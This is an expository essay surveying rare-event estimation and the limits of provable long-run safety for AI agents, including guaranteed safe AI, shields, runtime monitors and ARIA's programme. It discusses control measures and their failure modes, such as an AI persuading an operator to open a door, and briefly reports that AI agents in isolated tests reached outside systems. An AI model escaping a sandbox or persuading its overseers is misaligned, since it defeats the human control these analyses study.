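Engineers sometimes estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. They design flood defences for water levels higher than any on record by extrapolating from the levels they have measured. Those who reject the view that nothing can be concluded about an unobserved catastrophe argue that we can do the same for other rare accidents, or cause them deliberately in a safe place.

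The simplest way to provoke a rare event is to make it common in a simulator and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose a severe gust hits one drone flight in a million, and we want to know how often gusts cause crashes. If 30 of 1,000 simulated flights with a gust end in a crash, the estimated probability of a crash due to a gust is 0.03 × 0.000001, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ per flight. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million flights to produce three such crashes. But the method requires the designer to know that gusts occur, how often they occur and how they act on the drone. If the simulator leaves out the real danger, the estimate will be wrong because it will still be 3 × 10⁻⁸.

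Researchers have recently worked on similar methods for language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) formally defines the task as estimating the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a distribution of inputs, even when that probability is far below one over the number of samples. At such low probabilities, plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The paper considers models that always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) and estimates how often they choose a particular token. This is far from estimating the probability of a harmful act, but a program can check the property exactly.

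Another approach uses the randomness of a language model's answers. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have some probability of answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates these elicitation probabilities for a set of test queries, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast how the risk grows with the number of queries.

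Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁹ among 100 queries, 10⁻⁷ among 1,000 and 10⁻⁵ among 10,000. If the trend continues, it will be about 0.1 among a million. A developer can therefore expect the behaviour to appear after release even though it has never occurred in a test. The forecast uses more information than a record of no occurrences, because the elicitation probability of each query measures how close the model came to the behaviour.

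The forecast fails if the trend breaks, for instance because a few users write queries unlike any of the test queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* expresses the hope that past queries are representative of future ones for many kinds of risk. It leaves to future work how to test the fit of each forecast, how to tell whether the evaluation set captures the tail, and how to attach uncertainty estimates. It also discusses searching for inputs that trigger the behaviour. Such a search can find cases too rare to matter in practice, and it can miss others because it looks in the wrong place or gets stuck.

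*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested forecasts of this kind on 7,725 queries, 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. It used 30 per cent of them for evaluation and treated the rest as deployment. From the risks of the evaluation queries, it estimated the probability that the worst deployment query would exceed a given level of risk. It found these estimates reliable at different levels of harmfulness.

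This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly mild, because deployment was only a little more than twice the size of the evaluation set and both came from the same collection of paraphrases. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds some level of risk, then by the rule of three, up to 0.13 per cent of all queries could still do so, or up to about seven of the 5,400 in deployment. A tighter bound requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

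For still rarer events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) looks for errors in methods that extrapolate from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Transforming the activations so that they are uncorrelated does not make them independent, and their distribution has heavy tails. In experiments, the resulting distortion led mostly to overestimates of rare events. Overestimates are less dangerous than underestimates, but they can still mislead a developer about which of two models is safer. The paper also introduces a family of "proper" scoring rules for such estimates, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

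One of the estimators it evaluates breaks a rare event into steps. Suppose a score measures how close a model is to producing the forbidden output. The method finds inputs that reach a first level, then looks among similar inputs for those that reach a higher one, and so on, and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each level. If there are nine levels and one in ten of the inputs tried reaches each, the product is 10⁻⁹, although the method never has to observe anything rarer than one in ten.

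This requires events that come with near misses, and the two-button environments have none. A failed press of the pond button looks exactly like a failed press of the flag button, so no score rises as the robot gets closer to the pond. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about software. A mechanical engineer can overload a beam to measure its safety margin, because the strain increases steadily with the load. Software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so it can pass tests close to a failure without any sign that the failure is near.

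Language models are easier to study than environments because a developer has the whole model, can run it on any input as often as necessary and can inspect its internal computations. But the developer does not know what users will ask or what will happen after the model acts, just as a learner does not know the transition probabilities of an MDP.

### A small risk and no risk

A clean record is useful evidence even about a catastrophe that has never been observed. If the trials are representative, N clean trials give an upper bound of 3/N on p, the probability of catastrophe per trial, in every environment. The risk over the next T trials is therefore at most 3T/N, which is 1 per cent when there are 300 clean trials for every future one. The bound becomes useless only when T approaches N/3, so a learner that cannot guarantee G safe may still have good evidence that the next thousand steps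 will be safe.

Kalra and Paddock choose a tolerable death rate and then calculate the driving distance needed to demonstrate it, whereas the theorem concerns PAC-learnability, which fixes the number of samples first. Tolerating a shortfall of ε does not help in the PAC setting, because any positive accident rate leads to an accident with probability 1 on an endless run.

Imagine two cars that drive forever, one of which crashes on average once in a million miles and the other once in 100 billion. Both satisfy G ¬crash with probability 0, so the formula gives no reason to prefer the second car, though any buyer would. The preference makes sense because a car drives a limited distance and because people accept small risks in exchange for getting somewhere. An objective based on accidents per mile ranks the cars correctly, and testers can estimate that rate for events as common as injuries.

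The unobserved-catastrophe view is broader than the theorem in one respect, because it also applies to learnable objectives. Discounted rewards are PAC-learnable, but the number of samples needed depends on how small ε is compared with the range of possible rewards. Suppose that a robot earns up to 1 per episode and loses 10⁹ in a catastrophe. To keep the expected loss from catastrophes below 1 per episode, their probability has to be below 10⁻⁹, and demonstrating that takes 3 billion episodes without a catastrophe. The theory guarantees that a finite number of episodes is enough, but that number may be far larger than anyone can run.

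A guarantee without a time limit is possible only if p = 0. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that this case deserves separate treatment. Good development practice, testing and proof aim to remove faults or show that there are none, so they are evidence for a "probability of perfection" rather than for a particular small failure rate. The distinction matters most over long periods. For an observer without prior knowledge, the probability of surviving t more hours, t₀/(t₀ + t), falls towards zero as t grows. But if there is a 90 per cent probability that the system has no faults, the probability of survival never drops below 90 per cent.

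Trials without a catastrophe greatly raise the probability that a system is perfectly safe only if an unsafe system would probably have failed during them. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in each trial is equally likely to be zero or one in a million. After 3 million trials without a catastrophe, the probability that the chance is zero rises from 50 to 95 per cent. If the alternative to zero is one in a billion, the same trials raise it only to 50.1 per cent. Most of the confidence that a catastrophe is impossible therefore has to come from understanding how the system works.

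A proof can supply such understanding, but Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. In 2011 they added that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

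## What must be known in advance to guarantee behaviour without a time limit?

Trials without failures can show that a risk is small, but a guarantee about endless runs usually needs some risks to be exactly zero, so the learner needs information that samples can't provide. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) sort settings by what the learner knows about the transitions. It may know every probability, only which transitions are possible (the support), or only a positive lower bound on p_min, the smallest probability of any possible transition. They conclude that without any of this knowledge, guarantees for endless runs are impossible in general.

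### Which transitions are possible

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) restates the result that the support alone determines whether some policy can satisfy a formula with probability 1. If the ferry has a fixed chance of coming at each step, the robot waiting on the riverbank reaches the flag with probability 1, whether that chance is one in ten or one in ten billion. If the ferry cannot come, waiting never succeeds. The support also determines which of the two buttons leads to the pond.

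The same is true of staying dry. The procedure for finding a terminal safe set only checks whether an action could lead out of the set, so a designer who knows the support can run it without drawing any samples.

When no policy is certain to succeed, knowing the support is not enough to find the best one. The support still determines the set of states from which the formula can be satisfied with probability 1, but the policy most likely to reach that set depends on the transition probabilities. Suppose a robot must pull one of two levers. The first leads to the flag with probability 0.9 and to the pond with probability 0.1, and the second has these probabilities reversed. Each lever can lead to either place, so the support is the same for both and doesn't show that the first is nine times as likely to succeed.

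A few samples can fill this gap. If the learner knows that one lever has odds of 9 to 1 and the other 1 to 9, but not which is which, it can pull one lever three times and identify it from the majority of outcomes. The probability of error is then 0.028.

Now suppose that the levers often jam, so that each pull works with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The proof from the two buttons still applies. Any policy's success probabilities in the two possible environments add up to 1, and the best possible probability in each is 0.9, so no policy is ε-optimal in both when ε is below 0.4. The learner again needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples, and this bound grows without limit as p approaches 0. So knowing the support does not make F goal PAC-learnable in the strict sense, which requires a number of samples fixed in advance.

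But this learner can detect when it has enough evidence. It is given that a pull can work, so it keeps pulling until it has that evidence, which happens with probability 1. Kueffner and colleagues describe the usual method in statistical model checking, which estimates satisfaction probabilities from samples. The learner samples transitions, computes a confidence interval for each probability and derives lower and upper bounds on the best satisfaction probability. It repeats this with more samples until the bounds are within ε of each other.

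Kueffner and colleagues found that most published versions of this stopping rule allow the full error probability δ in every round, which invalidates their proofs. A learner that repeats the calculation until the result looks precise enough has many chances to be wrong. With ten independent rounds, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 40 per cent. One remedy is to allow δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. Kueffner and colleagues use more efficient intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once, and report needing 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method. They could not make the existing tools fail reliably in practice, because those tools use very cautious intervals.

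Sometimes the support is easier to know than the probabilities. An engineer may know that a message can get lost without knowing how often. In a gearbox or a computer program, the design limits which states can follow which. The learner must also know every available action, because, as Kueffner and colleagues point out, a single unknown action can completely change the best satisfaction probability. Finally, the learner must always see exactly which state it is in. If it sees only part of the state, no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon problem, even when the structure is known.

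Samples can show that a transition is possible but not that the list of possible transitions is complete. For the levers, the list might omit a third place where the robot could end up. For a dock, it might omit an outcome caused by a worn brake.

### A lower limit on every probability

Knowing p_min lets the learner infer from samples which transitions are possible. Suppose a robot stands still on a tile near the water, and the designer knows that p_min = 0.01, meaning every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If drifting off the tile were possible, the probability of 299 steps without drifting would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 0.05. With δ = 0.05, the learner may therefore treat drifting as impossible after 299 steps without it.

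By the rule of three, 299 clean steps show that the probability of drifting is at most about 0.01. Combined with the assumption that this probability is either zero or at least 0.01, they imply that it is zero. A guarantee that the robot will stay dry forever requires a probability of zero, which neither the samples nor the assumption can establish alone.

The guarantee depends on the assumption being correct. Suppose the true probability of drifting is 0.0001. The robot then passes the same test with probability 0.9999²⁹⁹, or about 97 per cent. When it passes, the learner certifies that standing on this tile satisfies G ¬water with probability 1, although the true probability is 0. Half of all robots that rely on the certificate will drift off within about 6,900 steps. The δ of 0.05 does not account for this error, because its calculation assumes that p_min is right.

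A cautious designer can assume a smaller p_min and pay for it in samples, as the following table shows for δ = 0.05.

| Assumed p_min | Clean samples needed | Chance of missing a transition with probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 5% |

A learner has to apply the test to the whole environment. A grid with nine tiles and five actions has up to 405 transitions. To keep the total chance of error at 5 per cent, the learner can allow each transition an error probability of 0.05/405. With p_min = 0.01, this takes 896 samples of each tile-action pair, or about 40,000 in all. Kueffner and colleagues describe a version that does not need a list of possible outcomes. The learner estimates a lower limit for the probability of each outcome it has seen. When these limits add up to at least 1 − p_min, it can conclude that it has seen every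 possible outcome.

Knowing p_min thus restores a guarantee, but it can require very many samples. Kueffner and colleagues report that an early algorithm by Brázdil and co-authors, which relies on p_min and a limit on the number of states and actions, needs an astronomical number of samples even on toy examples.

Kueffner and colleagues give two cases in which a designer could know p_min, the lower bound on transition probabilities. In chemical reactions, limits on the reaction rates are typically known, and in models written for the PRISM model checker, the bound can be read from the model's text. The author of a simulator can likewise read it from the code. A bound is much harder to justify for a physical environment, because it must hold for every transition, including failures that nobody has thought of. p_min also depends on the length of a time step. If a robot that drifts with probability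 0.01 per second goes from making one decision a second to ten, the probability of drift per step falls to about 0.001, and a p_min of 0.01 is then too high.

### How long runs take to settle

Other guarantees assume a limit on how long the environment takes to show its long-run behaviour. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, define the ε-recurrence time of an environment under a fixed policy as the smallest number of steps T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T has visited every state of some closed group twice. A closed group is a set of states that the run can never leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. For an MDP, T is the largest such value over all policies that look only at the current state. Their algorithm takes T as an input and samples runs of that length.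 It treats every action it has not tried often enough as if it led to success, so that the agent explores it, and stops when its current policy cannot reach such an action within T steps. The number of samples is polynomial in T and the other inputs.

The learner cannot check T from its data. In the two-button environment with p = 0.000001, a robot that keeps pressing needs about 4.6 million steps to settle with probability 0.99. After a thousand failed presses, it has only revisited its one state, just as it would in a settled run. A designer who knows p_min can calculate an upper limit on T using Perez and colleagues' formula, 2|S| · log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^|S|). For nine states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 95 billion steps. It is this large because it allows for an environment that settles only after nine unlikely steps in a row. Kueffner and colleagues object to a related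 measure, the mixing time, arguing that it is as hard to compute as the satisfaction probability itself.

For reachability, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee proposed the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target among runs that reach it. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, extend it to two-player games. They explain that a small value rules out environments where every optimal policy waits for an extremely long time. If a policy's average is L steps, at most a fraction ε of its successful runs take longer than L/ε steps, so a learner can replace F goal with a deadline and lose few successful runs. For a ferry that comes once in 1,000 steps, L is 1,000, and a deadline of 100,000 steps loses at most 1 per cent of them.

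Again, the data can't confirm the assumption. Suppose the designer assumes L = 10 and sets the deadline at 1,000 steps, but the ferry comes on average once in a million steps. Within the deadline, waiting succeeds with probability 0.001 and jumping into the river with probability 0.2, so the learner jumps. The data still seem to support the assumption, because runs that would have taken longer were cut off at the deadline and all the successful ones were short.

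For some formulas, a limit on settling time is not enough. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, use the transient time B, the longest average time before a run enters states to which it will keep returning. They show that a learner with a generative model needs on the order of B/ε² samples per state-action pair, up to logarithmic factors, when the objective is to reach a target and stay there. For objectives like G F check, which require infinitely many visits, the order becomes 1/p + B/ε², where p is a lower limit on certain transition probabilities. They prove that the 1/p term is unavoidable.

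Suppose, for example, that a monitoring program has two settings. One never runs the health check, and the other runs it once in a million steps on average and then returns to its usual state. With either setting, the program settles into its long-run pattern almost at once, so B is at most 1. But the learner needs on the order of a million samples to find out which setting satisfies G F check.

For staying dry, B has the same effect as a value of p_min. A robot that drifts off a tile for good with probability p per step takes 1/p steps on average to do so. A designer who assumes that B is at most 1,000 therefore also assumes that any such drift has a probability of at least 0.001 per step.

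### Knowledge from a model or a person

The outside knowledge discussed so far helps the learner interpret its samples. A shield uses outside knowledge to block actions that, according to a model, could lead to a violation. Kueffner and colleagues mention shields as an option when the agent must be safe during exploration, since their own method deliberately explores unsafe states.

On the row of five tiles, where a current on D and E carries the robot towards the water, the designer can build a shield before any learning starts. Running the procedure for terminal safe sets on the model gives the tiles A, B and C, together with the actions that are certain to keep the robot there. Whenever the learner proposes another action, such as moving from C to D, the shield replaces it with a permitted one. If the model includes every transition that can really happen, the robot satisfies G ¬water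 with probability 1, both during and after training, even if the learner proposes actions at random. The model needs no probabilities, and it can leave out the flag and anything else that doesn't affect whether the robot gets wet.

If the model includes transitions that never happen, the shield is stricter than necessary, but any guarantee it gives still holds. If the model allows drift on every tile, the safe set is empty and the shield can't guarantee anything. For F goal, however, extra transitions can make the guarantee false. If the model includes a ferry that no longer runs, waiting is guaranteed to succeed in the model, but the real robot waits forever. So a designer who lists extra transitions to be cautious about water risks a false guarantee of reaching the flag.

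It therefore makes sense to split the task. The shield can enforce G ¬water, while the agent learns to reach the flag within H steps, which is a finitary objective. If the model is complete, the resulting policy never enters the water. With high probability, it also performs within ε of the best policy that the shield allows.

When nobody has such a model, a person may still know what to do in each situation. Plaut and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that learning by trial and error works only if no catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, is possible. They let the agent ask a mentor for help and compare its chance of avoiding catastrophe with the mentor's. They assume the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Even so, they prove that in general an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be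 almost certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn by the usual standards, there is an algorithm whose rate of questions and shortfall relative to the mentor both approach zero over time.

Avoiding catastrophe can be easy for an agent that does nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore adds rewards and guarantees that the agent also earns nearly as much as the mentor, even in environments with traps. The paper contrasts this with Kosoy's 2019 result, in which the agent eventually does as well as the best policy, and so may surpass the mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

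To see what these assumptions involve, suppose the robot asks for help whenever its situation differs noticeably from all those it has asked about. If two features describe a situation and the robot distinguishes ten levels of each, it will ask at most 100 questions. With ten features, it could ask up to ten billion. The bound in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The robot is also in danger if two situations look similar but call for different actions, such as wet pavement and thin ice. And the mentor can't warn the robot about a danger the mentor doesn't know about. If neither of them knows about the one-in-a-million drift, the mentor will approve of standing on the tile and the robot will do it.

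### What a learner can do without such knowledge

One option is to drop the requirement that the learner reach any ε the user chooses. Yang calls the resulting guarantee best-effort. For example, an algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger takes a time budget and returns a policy and an error interval. The interval can be as wide as 1, which gives no information because every satisfaction probability lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm also relies on p_min. Without any such assumption, what the learner can achieve depends on the formula.

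Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs of a fixed policy, each 500 steps long, reach the flag. Those 900 satisfy F goal whatever happens next, so with 95 per cent confidence the policy's probability of satisfying it is at least about 0.88. This lower bound requires no knowledge of the environment. The upper bound stays at 1, because the other 100 runs might have reached the flag later.

For G ¬water, the limits are reversed. If 100 of the 1,000 runs got wet, the satisfaction probability is at most about 0.92, but the lower limit is 0 because the other 900 might all have got wet later. The lower limit would still be 0 if no run had got wet, since no number of steps without drifting can show that the risk of drifting is exactly zero. So a learner without prior knowledge can support a guarantee of reaching the goal eventually but not of staying safe forever.

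Another option is to accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit. In 2021, Alur and colleagues left open whether a single algorithm could approach the best policy for every LTL formula in every MDP. Palasamudram and colleagues credit Le and colleagues with the first such algorithm, in 2024. It translates the formula into an average-reward objective and solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1.

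Palasamudram and colleagues reach a stronger result by guessing p_min. They concentrate on F goal, since established methods reduce other LTL formulas to it. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that p_min is 1/2ᵏ and sets ε and δ to the same value. It then simulates the environment long enough to meet the PAC standard under these assumptions, and outputs a policy. The proof has three steps:

1. At some stage the guess falls to the true p_min or below, and from then on the PAC guarantee is valid at every stage.
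2. At some stage ε becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, among those that look only at the current state. After that, any ε-optimal policy of this kind is exactly optimal.
3. The values of δ add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

With probability 1, the algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies after some finite stage. In the riverbank example, where the ferry comes with probability 0.00001, the algorithm's guess is low enough from stage 17 onwards. The probability that any stage from then on produces the wrong policy is at most 1/2¹⁶, or about one in 65,000. Before stage 17, the algorithm may repeatedly recommend jumping.

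The user cannot tell which of these periods the algorithm is in. Its stopping point would depend on p_min and on the gap between policies, and Palasamudram and colleagues stress that the critical stages appear only in the proof and are never inputs to the algorithm. A recommendation that has stayed the same for ten stages can still change at the eleventh. In their experiments on standard benchmarks, optimal policies appeared quickly. This is encouraging for environments without very rare events, but it provides no way to recognise the right stage in other environments.

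Yang defines a similar notion, limit PAC-learnability, for objectives in general. An objective has this property if a sequence of PAC-learnable objectives approaches it, meaning that for every policy in a fixed finite set, the probability that the policy's score under the sequence's objectives differs noticeably from its score under the real objective tends to zero. The learner works through the sequence, and "at some unknown but finite step" its policies become near-optimal for the real objective. For F goal, the sequence can be "reach the goal within n steps" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. On the riverbank, waiting becomes better than jumping at n = 224 if the ferry comes once in 1,000 steps, and at about n = 22,300 if it comes once in 100,000.

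Some objectives need two limits. To require that the robot repeatedly reach the flag and retrace its steps, Yang uses one number for how many starting points to check and another for how many steps to look ahead. The second has to grow faster, for example as n² when the first grows as n, or the approximation would reject runs that just need more time. Yang argues that the guarantee is valuable, although it puts no bound on how long learning takes, because the learner at least works towards the right objective. A learner that uses a surrogate with a fixed discount factor may settle on the wrong policy, however many samples it gets.

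These methods assume that the learner can restart the environment. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the agent learn during a single endless run, without restarts. The method translates the formula into average reward and converges to an optimal policy under two restrictions. First, the environment must be communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. A weaker condition, which also allows states that the agent is bound to leave for good eventually, is enough. Second, the formula must be an absolute liveness property, which means that any run that satisfies it still does so after any finite sequence of steps is added at the beginning.

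The formula G F check is an absolute liveness property, because a program that runs its checks infinitely often does so regardless of how it started. Every run that violates a safety property has a beginning that no continuation can repair, but no finite beginning can violate an absolute liveness property. The only formula in both classes is therefore one that every run satisfies. Safety properties are excluded by the method of Kazemi and colleagues, not by average reward itself. The reward machine of Alur and colleagues shows that average reward can represent G safe.

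Both restrictions make sense for an agent that has only one run. It will make mistakes while it learns, so the environment must let it recover, and it must still be possible to satisfy the formula after those mistakes. For the robot and the pond, the method cannot handle G ¬water, but it can handle F G ¬water, which the robot satisfies even if it falls in a thousand times and then stays dry forever.

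## Can logical objectives still make alignment verifiable?

Samples alone cannot support a guarantee about endless runs, so the guarantee must also rely on other knowledge of the environment. One option is to write that knowledge down as a world model, which describes the environment's dynamics, and prove that the agent is safe relative to it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed safe AI as a family of approaches that combine a world model with a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof that outsiders can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

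Temporal logic is one of several languages for the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" broadly, to mean the most important requirements on a system, not the technical class that contains G ¬water. They also accept results weaker than a proof that nothing can go wrong, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or only a guarantee that the verifier's answer would become correct with unlimited computation. They rate methods with only this last guarantee 6 or 7 on their 0-to-10 scale of verifiers, and think that strong guarantees need at least an 8.

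In a thesis that approaches alignment from the learner's side, Yang argues that a truly safe and aligned AI system needs a formal statement of what the user intends and a way to learn policies that maximise it with guarantees. Yang concedes that this is too strict for tasks such as writing humorous text, but considers it essential in autonomous driving, healthcare and finance. The guarantee is relative to the formal objective alone and needs no world model. This is more ambitious than a proof relative to a model, and Yang's own theorem rules it out for "never cause harm" without a deadline. Yang says the thesis offers no end-to-end solution.

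### What a proof leaves out

The impossibility theorem does not affect a verifier's proofs, because the verifier starts from a model that already contains the transition probabilities, or at least lists the possible transitions. On the row of five tiles, a model checker can prove that a robot stays dry forever if it never leaves A, B and C.

The proof applies to the model, which may not match the real floor. If the model omits a one-in-a-million drift from C to D, the proof remains valid, but a robot that stays on C eventually gets wet. As with the dead button, clean test runs cannot rule out such a drift. In 2026, AI agents in supposedly isolated tests reached outside systems, a transition the tests' designers had assumed was impossible.

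Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, the specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.000001, this bound is 0.999 for a thousand steps, 0.37 for a million, 0.00005 for ten million and zero for an endless run. Someone also has to justify ε. If they do so by testing, the rule of three requires about 3/ε steps without an error, and the result applies only to situations that the tests reached.

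They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This keeps each proof short, but as with cutting a deployment into episodes, the overall risk stays the same unless something learned in one period improves the model for the next.

Over long runs, a model works better if it lists the possible events without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then shows that the specification holds whichever of them occur. Suppose a robot is on a pier of nine tiles, numbered from the water's edge, with a wall at the inland end. At each step it can move one tile, and the wind may push it one tile towards the water. If the robot always walks inland from tile 1, and either stands still or walks inland from tile 2, it can make any move on the other tiles and will never fall in, however often the wind blows.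 The drawback is that the robot can never choose to walk to tile 1, even if the flag is there, because a gust during the move from tile 2 would carry it into the water.

Now suppose the wind can also push the robot two tiles. If the model omits these strong gusts, the proof no longer applies to the real pier, because a strong gust on tile 1 puts even a retreating robot into the water. If the model includes them, there is no long-run guarantee to prove, because enough strong gusts in a row can push a retreating robot into the water from any tile. The robot may still be extremely safe. If the air is otherwise calm and each step independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a strong gust, a robot waiting at the wall falls in only after about eight strong gusts in quick succession. The probability that eight given steps all bring one is 10⁻⁴⁸. This robot satisfies G ¬water with probability 0,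 but it would easily meet a limit on yearly risk. The probabilistic specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues allow are more useful here than the plain formula.

Some specifications need no world model because they concern only the system's outputs. For instance, a speed controller can be proved never to issue a command above one metre per second in any environment. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model one can verify only how outputs depend on inputs, not what the outputs lead to. A robot that obeys the speed limit can still, for example, push someone down a flight of stairs.

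### The dispute over world models

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model of the things that matter. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Before it landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to establish that bugs in its onboard software would not cause a failure, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson estimates that about 50 per cent of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the total risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate to about 40 per cent.

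Dickson concludes that the best one can hope for is a guarantee about a rough approximation of physical behaviour over a short period, which is close to what (1 − ε)ⁿ expresses. The disagreement is about whether this should be called a "guarantee", and how small ε can be for the threats people worry about.

The prospects for verification look poor for biological threats. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell. Even with the right laws, the simulation would have to start from detailed measurements of the body. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

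A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the proposal was much narrower, namely a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson's description and the commenter's both fit *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper lists such synthesisers among its easy, near-term applications, and checking an order against a list of forbidden sequences requires no model of the human body. But its worked examples also include a "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a limit. That verification requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, so Dickson's objection applies to it in full.

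Martinez Suñé replies to Dickson that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification may contain probabilities. That is a fair reading of the definition, but Dickson also objects that a machine which makes a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time is of little interest. A useful limit would have to be far lower, and a lower limit requires a more accurate model.

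Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. Besides appealing to model uncertainty, they argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs a model good enough to find one path to harm, whereas a proof of safety needs a model that includes every such path.

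Their other argument, and the best reason for the framework, is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A regulator can challenge a written assumption that strong gusts never occur, but has trouble challenging one that is implicit in training data. The explicit assumptions may still turn out too uncertain to support a useful proof, in which case the effort would have been better used elsewhere.

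*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the framework against Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. A commenter on that post asks how one could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a list of possible reactions that leaves none out. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to model people by a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. Suppose an AI system can send messages to an operator who is able to open a door, and the specification is that the door stays closed. If the set allows the operator to open the door after any message, no system that sends messages can pass. If the set excludes opening the door, the proof assumes that nothing the system writes could persuade the operator to open it. The method works best where people's reactions have little effect on whether the specification is met.

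Another commenter on the same post calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". The commenter likes the plan to monitor the system while it runs, but thinks monitoring would be pointless if one believed in the guarantee. Monitoring is still useful alongside a guarantee, because the proof covers only the world as modelled and a monitor can look for signs that the real world differs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this, with a trustworthy backup controller that takes over if the model proves inaccurate. How much it helps depends on how much harm the first surprise does. If the robot on the pier gets an unexpected push of two tiles while it stands on tile 7, the monitor can send it to the wall and call an engineer. If it stands on tile 1, the same push puts it in the water before the monitor has any sign that the model is wrong.

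### When the agent learns its own model

Writing a world model by hand is slow, so some researchers propose that the agent learn it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda in which a verifier continuously analyses the learned model and feeds its results back into training. Delgrange writes that existing methods that combine learning and verification need an accurate model of the dangers, need to know the full dynamics, or fail to scale.

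In one of Delgrange's examples, an agent that delivers packages in a warehouse has trained mostly in the main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts the agent has never encountered also drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until there is enough data.

The learnability limit applies directly to this proposal because its model is learned from samples. Delgrange acknowledges that learning ordinary LTL objectives is intractable in general and recommends discounted logics, which are PAC-learnable but give late collisions little weight. Marking uncertified routes still improves on a learned model that makes confident predictions everywhere. A learned policy with no model has no long-run guarantee.

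### Where ARIA's programme stands

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, runs a programme built on these ideas. Its original thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that both the method and the second aim have changed.

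The change began in November 2025, when ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that general AI systems had improved faster than expected. The agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models and moved its £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann now thinks a timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, and the programme aims to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA (2026) also announced that Ammann was replacing David Dalrymple as director. The funding for tools is fully committed, but money for applications was still available in May. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

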